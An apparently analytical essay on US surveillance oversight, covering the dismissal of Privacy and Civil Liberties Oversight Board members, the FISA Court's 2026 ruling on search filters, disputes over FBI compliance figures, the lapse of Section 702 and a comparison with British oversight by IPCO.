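Almost at once, the Board was left without members, from 2008 to 2012, under one Republican and one Democratic President. It lacked a quorum again from early 2017 to October 2018, and for some months between mid-2021 and early 2022. Including the period since January 2025, the Board has been unable to act officially for well over a third of the time since the start of 2008.

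Vacancies are harder to challenge than dismissals. A dismissed member can sue, but nobody has an obvious right to demand that the President nominate someone. It's also hard to tell whether a President is leaving seats empty to silence the Board or just hasn't filled them yet. Either way, the Board can't vote on the agencies' programs without a quorum.

A President can empty the Board by not replacing members as their terms end. The law delays this by allowing members to stay for up to a year afterward, or until the Senate confirms a successor if that happens sooner. Without the one-year limit, a President could no longer empty the Board this way, but he could keep a friendly member in office indefinitely by never naming a replacement.

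### January 2025

When President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the Board had four members. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was a Democrat, as were Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. Beth Williams was a Republican. Trump had first nominated Felten and LeBlanc in 2018.

On January 21, Trent Morse, the deputy director of the White House personnel office, emailed the three Democrats and asked them to resign by the close of business on January 23. He said the President would terminate their positions if they did not. He gave no reason. Felten and LeBlanc did not resign and kept working on Board business through January 27.

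That day they lost access to their email accounts. By their account, which the judge in their lawsuit treated as undisputed, Morse had told Williams to carry out the dismissals, and she had the staff revoke their access and stop listing them as active members on the Board's website. Later that day Morse confirmed by email that their positions had ended the previous Thursday at 17:01. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the President's official order, Morse replied that the email was the order. Franklin also lost her position, while Williams kept hers.

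Franklin would have left within days anyway, because her extra year ended on January 29. The Board lost its quorum because of the other two dismissals. Felten could have stayed until January 2026 and LeBlanc until January 2028, so they and Williams would have made up the required three members. When Felten's time ended, the Board would have needed another confirmed member to keep its quorum.

The members had been working on the Board's regular report to Congress, a report on facial recognition in airport security, and a new report on Section 702. Felten and LeBlanc told the court that without them the Board was very unlikely to finish the Section 702 report before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law, which was then due to expire in April 2026. The government replied that updating the 2023 report would take much less time than they claimed. The government was right about the timing,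 but the update was the staff report, which the Board never voted on. Felten and LeBlanc were two of the three members who recommended in 2023 that searches for information about Americans require court approval. If they had stayed, they would have had a say in most of the work on the update.

The Board stays open when it loses its quorum. The government told the court that the staff could continue projects that a full Board had opened, and that the staff and individual members could publish reports. The dismissed members replied that the Board couldn't open new oversight projects or formally finish existing ones. If the NSA began a new surveillance program, the staff might be able to read about it, but the Board would need a quorum to open a formal review. A report by one member also can't include dissents.

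Williams was still the only member in April 2026. To regain its quorum, the Board would need the President to nominate at least two more people and the Senate to confirm them.

### Did Congress protect the members?

Felten and LeBlanc sued on February 24, 2025. The case went to Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the FISA Court. He had to decide whether Congress had protected the members from dismissal and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed that protection.

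American courts presume that a President may dismiss an official he appoints unless Congress clearly limits that power. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said Congress could do this either in the text of a law or through an agency's structure and function.

Walton found no protection against removal in the statute's text. Felten and LeBlanc pointed to their fixed terms and to the deleted "pleasure" clause, but in 1897 the Supreme Court had let a President remove a U.S. attorney before the end of a four-year term, treating the term as a maximum rather than a guarantee. Walton thought the 2007 rewrite, if anything, hurt the members' argument on this point, because Congress had revised the whole statute without adding a removal rule.

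Walton instead inferred protection from dismissal from the Board's structure and function. The 2023 case concerned the Administrative Conference of the United States, a body of 75 to 101 people, about half of them government employees, that advises agencies on their procedures. Its members had no such protection. Walton distinguished the Board because its five members may hold no other federal job, advise Congress as well as the President, and must tell Congress when an agency rejects their advice. They also often have to criticize the executive, as they did over the phone records in 2014. He concluded on May 21, 2025 that Congress could not have wanted them to do this work under the threat of dismissal.

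The government pointed out that inspectors general also investigate the executive, and that the President may remove them. Walton answered that inspectors general work under the general supervision of the head of their agency, and Board members do not. This is a legal difference, but the comparison still weakens the claim that oversight can't work without removal protection. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed the FBI's errors in the Carter Page applications although the President could have dismissed him. The Board's members wrote their critical reports of 2014 and 2023 under a statute that didn't expressly protect them from removal. Overseers without that protection can evidently do good work if the President leaves them alone, but they can't count on him to do so.

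On the constitutional question, Walton relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the FTC commissioners' removal protection. Later decisions had narrowed that precedent to expert boards that do not wield substantial executive power. The Board can't make rules, decide claims, punish anyone or issue a subpoena, so Walton doubted that it exercised any executive power at all.

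He declared both dismissals void and ordered the Board's staff and the White House personnel office to treat the two men as members. Following earlier cases, he directed the order at the President's subordinates rather than the President. He did not need to decide what counts as good cause for dismissal, because the government had never claimed to have any.

### The appeals court's stay

Walton's order was in force for just under six weeks. On July 1, 2025, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended it while the government appealed. They thought the government would probably win, because the Supreme Court had said four days earlier that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict the President's removal power.

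The judges acknowledged that the Supreme Court had sometimes inferred a protection from removal that Congress had not written down, but they read those decisions as covering only bodies that decide cases. Their main example was the War Claims Commission, which ruled on compensation claims arising from the Second World War. If a President could dismiss its members because he disliked a ruling, a claimant would not get a fair decision. The Board analyzes programs and gives advice, so the judges saw no similar reason to infer one.

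This is a reasonable rule for judges who don't want to guess what Congress meant, but it is less convincing as an account of which officials need independence. A claimant who loses before a biased tribunal at least knows he lost and can complain. People whose messages an agency collects in secret don't know they have an interest in the Board's work, so they won't notice if its members treat the agency leniently to keep their seats.

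Felten and LeBlanc also argued that their absence left the Board without a quorum. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument when it allowed the President to keep dismissed members off two other boards. The Supreme Court thought that forcing a President to work with officials he had removed would do more harm than keeping them out of office while the case continued.

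On July 18 the full appeals court refused to reconsider the stay, as a summary of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia case shows. Twenty states and the Arizona legislature then filed a brief supporting the government. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025) announced an opposing brief. The appeals court took the case off its calendar on October 1 to wait for a Supreme Court decision about the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

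The stay rested only on a prediction about the outcome, but delay alone gave the government much of what it wanted. Felten's right to remain in office expired in January 2026, before the court had heard the appeal. A final victory could return LeBlanc to the Board until January 2028, but if Williams were still the only other member, the two of them would not make a quorum.

### The case for presidential control

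In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that the FTC commissioners' removal protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion explains why a President should control the officials who act for him, and the reasons apply well beyond the FTC.

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President. He can't carry out the laws alone, so he needs subordinates, and he can't answer for what they do if he has to keep officials he no longer trusts. Roberts argued that the framers chose this arrangement deliberately. Most states then had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and some delegates wanted a council for the new national government too, but the supporters of a single President won. Alexander Hamilton argued that dividing the executive among several people would hide mistakes and make it hard to know whom to blame.

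The first Congress took the same view in 1789, when it accepted that the President could dismiss the heads of the new departments. James Madison described a chain in which every official depends on the President, and the President depends on the people. In 1926, the Supreme Court relied on this history to strike down a law that prevented the President from firing a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

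Roberts also doubted that removal protection makes officials independent of politics. Congress still writes an agency's laws and approves its budget. An official who no longer has to please the President may work harder to please Congress, and voters will find it even harder to tell who is responsible.

These arguments are especially strong for secret counterterrorism programs. If an attack succeeds because an agency gave up a useful tool, voters will blame the President, not a part-time Board member they have never heard of. A new President may also inherit a Board majority that his predecessor chose, whose members have years left to serve and a right to read his agencies' counterterrorism files. He might reasonably fear that they will publish damaging reports about programs they oppose on principle. Removal protection would prevent him from removing a member for that reason unless the member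 had done something seriously wrong.

But Madison's chain works only if voters can judge what the President's officials are doing. Voters can judge a postmaster by whether the mail arrives, but they can judge a secret program only if someone with access to it tells them about it, as the Board did in 2014. A President who can dismiss the people who would inform voters gains more control over his agencies without becoming more accountable to the voters.

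The argument is also weaker for officials who only give advice. If the FTC sues a company against the President's wishes, it uses government power that he can't direct. The Board can embarrass the President by recommending that the NSA end a program, but he can refuse, and he remains fully responsible for that choice.

A defender of presidential control could answer that Congress doesn't need the Board for this. Its intelligence committees have their own access to secret programs, and no President can dismiss their members. Congress can also refuse to renew a surveillance law. This is a serious answer, but the committees have existed since the 1970s and Congress still created the Board, presumably because it wanted help.

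### What *Slaughter* left open

*Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which Walton had based the constitutional half of his ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly to protect board members. The Supreme Court did not rule out all removal protections. An agency that exercises no executive power may still fall outside the President's removal power, but the justices declined to define where executive power ends. They also left open how the ruling applies to specialized courts outside the regular judiciary.

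The FTC was an easy case because it enforces about 80 statutes, makes rules with the force of law and collects penalties worth billions of dollars. The Board does none of this. The government argued before Walton that the Board still performs executive functions, because it advises the President on national security and coordinates the work of agencies' privacy officers. That seems a weak basis for comparing it with the FTC. But the appeals court has already described the Board's members as senior executive officers who answer only to the President, and judges who accept that description will probably not find that the exception applies.

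On the same day, the justices let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continued. Trump had said he was firing her for cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court held that his administration had not given her a proper chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Texas Standard reported that the vote was five to four.

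Cook's case does little to protect the Board's members from removal. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes her protection from removal as narrow and based on a long history of independent control over monetary policy. The Supreme Court traces that history to the first national banks, which Congress created soon after the founding. Independent oversight of intelligence agencies began only in the 1970s, so it has no comparable history.

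Cook's case shows what express protection against removal can achieve. Her statute allowed removal only for cause, so the President had to name a cause, and a court could then consider whether he had given her a fair chance to answer it. The Board's members received two days' notice and no accusation to dispute.

Some limits on dismissal can survive *Slaughter*, as the D.C. Circuit's decision of November 10, 2026 in *Abramowitz v. Lake* shows. The head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, can be fired only if a separate advisory board approves. The leaders of the agency above him tried to fire him without that approval. The court, in an opinion by Judge Pillard (2026), held that the requirement was consistent with the President's constitutional powers and upheld an order blocking the firing. But Congress had written that requirement into law. It also limited what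 an agency's leaders could do to a broadcaster, whereas the Board's case concerns what the President can do to officials he appointed himself.

The D.C. Circuit heard the Board members' case on November 17. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported their lawyer's argument that Congress showed its intent to block their firing when it took the Board out of the President's office and deleted a crucial clause from the statute. Walton had accepted these changes as evidence that Congress intended the Board to be independent, but not as enough on their own to restrict removal. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) warned shortly before the hearing that the case could affect other agencies. The judges do not appear to have ruled by early December.

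The judges could avoid the constitutional question by holding that Congress never protected the members from removal, the outcome predicted in the stay order. Congress could then add that protection to the statute, but a later President would probably challenge it under *Slaughter*. If the judges find that Congress did protect the members, they will have to decide whether a body that can only investigate and advise exercises any of the President's power.

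### Judges whom the President can't dismiss

The President can't remove the FISA Court's judges. Under the Constitution, federal judges keep their offices "during good Behaviour". Congress can remove them only if the House impeaches and the Senate convicts, and it can't cut their pay while they are in office. *Slaughter* doesn't affect this, because it concerns officials in the executive branch.

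| | Board, 2004–2007 | Board since 2007 | FISA Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | President; Senate confirms two of five | President; Senate confirms all five | Chief Justice, from sitting district judges |
| Term | None | Six years; may serve again | Up to seven years, once only |
| Who can dismiss | President, for any reason | In dispute | Congress, by impeachment |
| Party limit | None | Three of five | None |
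| Members needed for a decision | Three | Three | Usually one judge |

Walton could therefore consider holding NSA officials in contempt in 2009 without risking his job. In March 2025, President Trump called for Judge James Boasberg's impeachment over a deportation case unrelated to the FISA Court. A year later, Boasberg was still a federal judge and was publicly defending the FISA Court's record, whereas LeBlanc and Felten had lost their offices within a week of receiving an email.

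Having the Chief Justice select the judges also keeps the seats filled. He chooses from hundreds of judges whom the Senate has already confirmed, so he can replace a departing judge without waiting for a nomination or a vote. Since one judge can decide most applications, a single vacancy doesn't stop the court's work. Because judges can't serve a second term, they have no reason to please the Chief Justice in the hope of staying on.

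The drawback is that the Chief Justice, an unelected official, picks the whole court without publicly explaining his choices or answering questions about them. The Senate confirmed each judge to an ordinary trial court and may never have asked about surveillance. No rule requires party balance. In 2013, Republican presidents had first appointed ten of the eleven FISA judges to the bench, and critics accused Chief Justice Roberts of favoring judges with conservative or executive-branch backgrounds.

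That criticism has some merit, but the President who appointed a judge doesn't reliably predict how the judge will treat the agencies. George W. Bush appointed both Walton and John Bates, the judges who confronted the NSA over its phone-record searches and its upstream collection.

A judge with secure tenure may still have career reasons to avoid a conflict with the executive, since a district judge who hopes for a seat on an appeals court needs the President to nominate him. Tenure protects an overseer who acts on a problem, but it doesn't give him any more information with which to find one. The judges who missed the omissions in the Page applications already had secure tenure.

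Even if Board members had the same protection from dismissal, the executive might still try to cut off their access to classified information by revoking their security clearances.

### A European promise that relied on the Board

The Board's loss of its quorum also matters outside the United States. European Union law restricts companies from sending personal data to countries that don't protect it roughly as well as the EU does. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down arrangements for transfers to the United States. It was mainly concerned that American agencies could obtain too much of the data and that Europeans had no adequate way to complain.

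In October 2022, President Biden signed an order that set new limits on surveillance and led to the creation of the Data Protection Review Court, an executive-branch body that hears Europeans' complaints. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a third arrangement on this basis in July 2023. Under this arrangement, the Attorney General consults the Board when choosing the Review Court's judges. Biden's order also encourages the Board to check whether agencies have adopted the new limits and to review the complaints process every year.

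Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval, arguing among other things that the Review Court was not independent. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. It relied partly on a rule that the Attorney General may dismiss the Review Court's judges only for cause. But the executive branch made that rule and could change it without Congress's approval.

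The General Court also judged the Commission's approval by the law and facts of July 2023, when the Board had enough members to act. The dismissals eighteen months later therefore could not make the approval unlawful. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025, but such appeals are limited to points of law. The Commission must keep checking whether American protections still work, and it can suspend or withdraw its approval if they don't. So it must decide how much to rely on a yearly review if the Board doesn't have enough members to vote on it.

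## The search-filter ruling of March 2026 and who controls publication

With the Board down to one member, only the FISA Court could still make official decisions about Section 702. On March 17, 2026, it approved the surveillance for another year. According to press reports, it also objected to a type of search tool used by several agencies and ordered changes to it. The government has not published the opinion, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources and from members of Congress who have read it but can't discuss the details.

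### What a filter does

Suppose an FBI analyst is investigating a hacker in Minsk who is a Section 702 target. The analyst searches for the hacker's email address and gets 3,000 messages. This isn't a US-person query, because the hacker is a foreigner abroad. The analyst then opens a menu of people who corresponded with the hacker, picks a dentist in Denver, and sees only the 40 messages that the dentist sent or received.

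The FBI's main storage system for FISA data had a menu of this kind. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian news agency's summary of reporting by WIRED, calls the menu the "participants filter". The Volokh Conspiracy explains that officials did not originally regard narrowing the results as a separate query. There is some logic to this, since the analyst had already retrieved all 3,000 messages and could have found the dentist's by scrolling.

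But he ends up looking at one American's private correspondence, much as if he had typed her name into the search box. A typed search would have been subject to the 2024 rules on written reasons, approval and audits, and would have been counted in the yearly total. If using the menu isn't a query, those rules don't apply, the search isn't counted, and an auditor who checks every recorded query will never see it.

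No definition of a query will cover every way of finding an American's messages. PCLOB reports that the Justice Department told its staff of anecdotal evidence that FBI employees were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. Reading by hand isn't a query either, but it is too slow for an analyst to single out many people, while a filter takes seconds.

### How the court came to rule on filters

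In August 2024, four months after Congress tightened the rules on searches for Americans, Justice Department lawyers learned that the FBI was not following those rules when it used the filter. The FBI had not counted the searches, recorded the reasons or obtained approvals, and nobody had audited the searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a one-page brief, concludes that the true number of FBI searches for Americans in 2024 is unknown and probably always will be.

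The department told the court in February 2025, while the judge was reviewing that year's certifications. The court's rules require the government to report violations immediately, but this report took about six months. The department may have spent some of that time deciding whether what the filter did counted as a query. If so, the definition of a query helped delay the report, because the government's lawyers must decide that something is a violation before they report it.

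The FBI switched the tool off in March 2025, according to Mediafax, and later restored it with changes the Justice Department had approved. By then, the department had concluded that narrowing results to a participant should count as a separate query. The FBI now records and restricts each use of the tool on that basis, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

A year later, the court reportedly found that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA were all using filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. The *New York Times* reported that the court treated narrowing the results to one American's messages as a search for that person, and that it ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters (IBTimes UK). The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability to Use* (2026) attributes the *Times*'s description of the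 ruling to a person familiar with it.

Two members of Congress from different parties have confirmed under their own names that the court found something wrong. Wyden (2026), who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues on April 13 that the court had found "major compliance problems" directly related to Americans' constitutional rights, and that the administration had not fixed them. Three days later, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, posted that he had read the opinion and that it raised serious concerns about how the FBI was applying Section 702. Neither publicly mentioned filters. That detail, the list of agencies and the order to rebuild the tools come from the press.

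The accounts also leave unclear which FBI filter the court faulted. The Brennan Center, relying on newspaper reports, describes the tool at issue in 2026 as a second, similar filter that the FBI used with the Justice Department's apparent approval. Mediafax says the original tool returned in modified form and the ruling dealt with filters more broadly. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the court faulted the modified tool, it rejected a fix the Justice Department had approved. If it faulted a different one, the department had fixed the filter it knew about and either missed or accepted another. The opinion would presumably settle this, and might also show how many Americans' messages analysts had read and whether an amicus argued against the filters.

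Wyden wrote in his April letter that the administration was considering an appeal, and the *Times* later reported that the Justice Department was appealing. No result is public. If the Court of Review sides with the government, it could reject the broader reading of "query" before the public has read the opinion that adopted it.

### The staff report's view of the FBI tool

The Board's staff published its report on Section 702 on April 2, 2026, sixteen days after the ruling. The staff wrote that the FBI had previously used the filter, and judged that the risk to privacy had probably been minimal because, except in rare cases, the filtered results would have overlapped heavily with the results of the analyst's first search (PCLOB).

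This reasoning is somewhat persuasive. In the example, the analyst already had grounds to search for the hacker, and the menu can only show him people who corresponded with the hacker. He couldn't use the menu to look up thousands of campaign donors, as an FBI analyst once did with ordinary searches.

But overlap doesn't answer the main objection. Every US-person query searches messages the government has already collected lawfully, and Congress regulates these queries anyway because it matters whether an official has a good reason to single out a particular American. The analyst may have had an excellent reason to search for the hacker but none to read the dentist's messages.

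The staff and the court may not have disagreed about the facts. The report covers the agencies' procedures as the court approved them in 2025, and it discusses the filter in one FBI system. But a reader of the public version would have thought officials had dealt with the problem, when the court had reportedly just found it at three agencies.

### What the compliance rates measure

While the opinion was still secret, the administration promoted the FBI's record. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet dated two days after the ruling, put the FBI's compliance rate on searches for Americans at 98.9 percent, and a second version dated March 25 repeated the figure. According to IBTimes UK, WIRED examined seven fact sheets on Section 702 from that month and found that none mentioned the court's objections.

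FBI Director Kash Patel gave a slightly higher figure at a hearing, saying that the FBI's queries were over 99 percent compliant "per the FISA Court itself", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The court's March 2025 opinion contains a figure of 99.1 percent, but the government supplied it, based on a sample of searches in 17 FBI field divisions that included searches for foreigners as well.

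The official rates differ mainly because they cover different periods or apply different tests:

| Rate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | PCLOB, citing the Attorney General | FBI searches for Americans that followed all the rules, April to November 2024 |
| 98.66% | Justice Department's inspector general | The same, April 2024 to April 2025 |
| 98.9% | *Section 702 By the Numbers* | Searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans and the Justice Department reviewed |
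| 99.1% | FISA Court, March 2025 | A sample of searches, for foreigners as well as Americans, that had a proper reason |
| 99.3% | Justice Department's inspector general | FBI searches for Americans that had a proper reason, April 2024 to April 2025 |

The inspector general took the 98.66 percent figure from the Justice Department's auditors. Most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

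The audits cover only searches that the FBI recorded as being for Americans. A search through an unrecorded filter is therefore left out of both the compliant searches and the total, so analysts could use such a filter every day without changing the compliance rate.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. If the FBI recorded 7,400 searches, about its number for 2025, and 98.5 percent followed the rules, about 7,289 searches would be compliant. (The rate comes from 2024, so even this starting point is only an illustration.) If analysts also made 2,000 searches through a filter, without approval or a written reason, all of those would break the rules. The total would rise to 9,400, and the compliance rate would fall to about 78 percent. Even 273 such searches would bring it just below 95 percent.

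The 2,000 is an invented number, and nobody outside the government knows whether the real one is larger or smaller. The lower rate also wouldn't mean that analysts had searched for information about 2,000 people without cause. If they had good reasons for nearly all the filtered searches but didn't record them, the share of searches with a proper reason would hardly change. Without records, though, auditors can't check whether analysts had those reasons.

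Definitions can make the FBI look worse, too. Analysts may run many searches in one batch, for example on every number in a captured terrorist's phone. If an analyst searches for 50 numbers and two fail the standard, auditors count all 50 searches as violations. From December 2023 through May 2024, the FBI's rate of improper searches was 5.29 percent. Without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, it would have been 1.61 percent (PCLOB). So a change of a few points in the official rate may show little about how most analysts behave.

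Counting filter use as a query also makes the totals harder to interpret. The FBI's searches for Americans rose by about a third from 2024 to 2025, which Wyden cited as a warning sign. Some of the rise could reflect searches through the modified filter that the FBI had not recorded before. But the Brennan Center argues that the 2025 totals for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA are too low because they still left out searches made with the filters at issue in the new ruling.

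The public figures don't show which effect is larger. The inspector general was more cautious about the FBI's record than the officials who quoted its compliance rates. He found that the widespread improper searching had ended, but wrote that he could not conclude the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", IBTimes UK reported.

### The duty to publish

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review every FISA Court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security requires keeping the opinion secret, the director may publish an unclassified summary instead. According to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026), the government must finish within 180 days.

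The government barely met that limit in 2025. It published the opinion refusing the rules for the drug certification on August 19, exactly 180 days after the ruling, and the opinion approving the other three certifications on September 12, after 178 days. The second opinion discussed the FBI's first filter, so the government had already found a way to publish a ruling on such a tool without revealing what it needed to protect.

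The opinion of March 17, 2026 was due for release by September 13, but members of Congress tried to get it earlier. In late April, when Section 702 was about to expire, Wyden agreed to a short extension of the law in return for a letter from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (The Intercept (2026)). Cotton and Warner asked the executive to publish the opinion within 15 days so that senators could consult it when they debated the renewal. Wyden had wanted the extension itself to require publication, but Cotton objected. The American Prospect (2026) pointed out that a letter left officials free to refuse. The executive had not released the opinion by May 15, the requested date.

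In July, Todd Blanche, then the acting Attorney General, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that he expected publication "in advance of the statutory deadline". This is still the government's clearest public statement on the matter. The White House, the Justice Department and ODNI did not answer WIRED's questions about the delay.

On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They demanded the opinion by November 6, along with an explanation naming the officials responsible. The opinion was still unpublished on December 4, 82 days late, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary.

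The government could have legitimate reasons for waiting. The opinion may describe in detail how analysts work, and the Justice Department may not want to publish a ruling it hopes to overturn. But a summary of the legal conclusions would reveal much less about their methods, and a pending appeal doesn't explain why Blanche promised publication months after the press had reported an appeal.

Missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. The surveillance continued, the opinion stayed classified, and the officials withholding it kept the power to do so. Congress could have made the court's approval of the surveillance expire if the agencies missed the deadline for publication. That would have given officials a strong reason to meet it, but it would also have made an important intelligence program depend on a declassification office finishing its work on time.

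The FISA Court can't easily publish its opinions on its own. Its rules let the judge who wrote an opinion ask for publication, but the court may first have the executive remove classified passages. Outsiders have even less influence. The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see the court's significant opinions, with as few redactions as security requires. The surveillance courts concluded that they had no power to decide the claim, and in November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

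The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the constitutional question open. The government had argued that even the Supreme Court lacked the power to review the surveillance courts' decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, writing that the Court should have taken the case. *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”*, from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that had joined the ACLU's side, quotes his dissent: "If these matters are not worthy of our time, what is?"

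An ordinary suit under the Freedom of Information Act is the remaining way to seek the opinion's release. EPIC filed one on November 24, 2026, after ODNI failed to respond to its October request. The missed deadline may help EPIC's case, but the Act exempts properly classified documents, and judges usually give heavy weight to an agency's prediction that disclosure would cause harm. EPIC may therefore face the same deference to claims of danger that has long protected the surveillance programs themselves.

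Members of Congress can read the opinion in a secure room, so it is less secret than the NSA programs were before the 1970s. Massie read it and announced that he would vote against renewal. Wyden also left classified letters for his colleagues, one describing the opinion (Wyden) and another describing a separate secret interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations had relied on. But members who read these papers can't tell voters what persuaded them, so Massie could report only that he had serious concerns. Anyone who disagrees with these members can't rebut them in public either.

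### The lapse and the fight over renewal

On April 29, 2026, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years. The renewal added criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules and required monthly ODNI reviews of every FBI search for an American, but it did not require a warrant. The House had attached it to an unrelated bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, and on June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

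Six days later the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. House Democrats had refused to support one while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting Director of National Intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, because the bill had no warrant requirement. The law lapsed on June 12. President Trump then made renewal harder by saying he would oppose it unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

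The sealed opinion may have lost the program some votes, as Massie's case suggests, but the argument over Pulte did more to cause the lapse. The lapse had little immediate effect on the agencies. The court's March approval lets them continue collecting until March 17, 2027, and they can still require companies to help. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications they collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared that companies would stop complying.

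That testimony is hard to reconcile with a letter he signed that month with the Attorney General and the director of the CIA. The three warned congressional leaders that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. They may have meant the danger after the court's approval runs out in March. But if so, Congress had about four months to debate the law, and the government had as long to publish the opinion.

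Supporters hoped to speed up renewal by adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued that the Senate didn't have two weeks to spend on FISA alone. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged the administration to finish before January, warning that a Democratic House and Senate would pass "a very different 702". Warner also thought renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill, while Senator Dick Durbin doubted it could pass at all.

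More than 25 civil-society groups objected on November 12 to adding the renewal to the defense bill during final negotiations, which would make members accept or reject the whole bill without a separate vote on whether the FBI needs a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The negotiators had not settled the question by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. If Congress acted by December 9, as the three officials had asked, most members would vote on the searches without having read what the court found wrong with them.

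## What British, Canadian, German and Dutch overseers do differently

American overseers rarely stop a program, and they learn of most violations from the agencies themselves. These problems could come from the secrecy that all intelligence oversight involves, or from choices Congress made. Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands also have secret surveillance and independent overseers, but give those overseers different powers, so comparing them with the United States helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

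### Britain: approval and inspection in one office

A British intelligence agency that wants to tap a phone or hack a computer needs a warrant from a minister. Except in urgent cases, a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the warrant before the agency can use it. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also sends inspectors to check what the agencies did with their warrants.

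The judges considered roughly 7,200 requests in 2024, including requests from the police, and refused 13, according to figures in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). They asked for more information in 93 cases and approved most of those requests after the applicant explained or revised them. The FISA Court works in much the same way.

IPCO's inspections are the larger difference. It carried out 393 in 2024, including 36 at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Members of its technology panel, who come from universities, government and industry, joined inspections at MI5, the domestic security service, and at GCHQ, which intercepts communications. IPCO has also written criteria to help inspectors recognize AI tools they should examine, including AI features built into ordinary office software.

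Inspectors can look into things that nobody has reported. In 2023, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, tablets and laptops. Both agencies were missing a considerable number, some of which may have held Top Secret material, although most had encryption or a PIN. The agencies had not kept proper track of who had which device. IPCO had also found several errors in 2021 at a government body that protects against eavesdropping, according to IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*.

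IPCO can compel agencies to hand over documents, but this can be slow. During an inspection in November 2023, it learned that applications for certain overseas operations cited Foreign Office documents it had never seen. The Foreign Office refused to share them, and in July 2024 the Foreign Secretary backed the refusal, claiming they were outside IPCO's remit. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, then sent a formal demand to the next Foreign Secretary and received the documents in September. The change of minister may have helped as much as the legal power. By contrast, the Board's statute gives it no further recourse if the head of an agency refuses to hand over documents.

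Britain's three main intelligence agencies made 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. IPCO called none of them "serious", but under British law an error is serious only if it significantly harmed someone and the public interest favors telling that person. Even several cases in which police went to the wrong address did not qualify. The rise in errors may partly reflect closer checking. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, which mostly cover people of no interest to it, rose from 43 to 113 after it began auditing its staff's searches more thoroughly. Most were typing mistakes.

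As in the United States, the agencies reported most of these errors themselves, but self-reporting can fail for years. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had unlawfully kept some of its intercepted data between late 2014 and 2019. People inside MI5 had known about serious problems with its storage systems for years, but the agency didn't tell IPCO until early 2019. Judges had meanwhile approved MI5's warrants, relying on the same inaccurate assurances about its data handling that the minister saw, so their approval added little protection.

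### Canada: one office approves, another investigates

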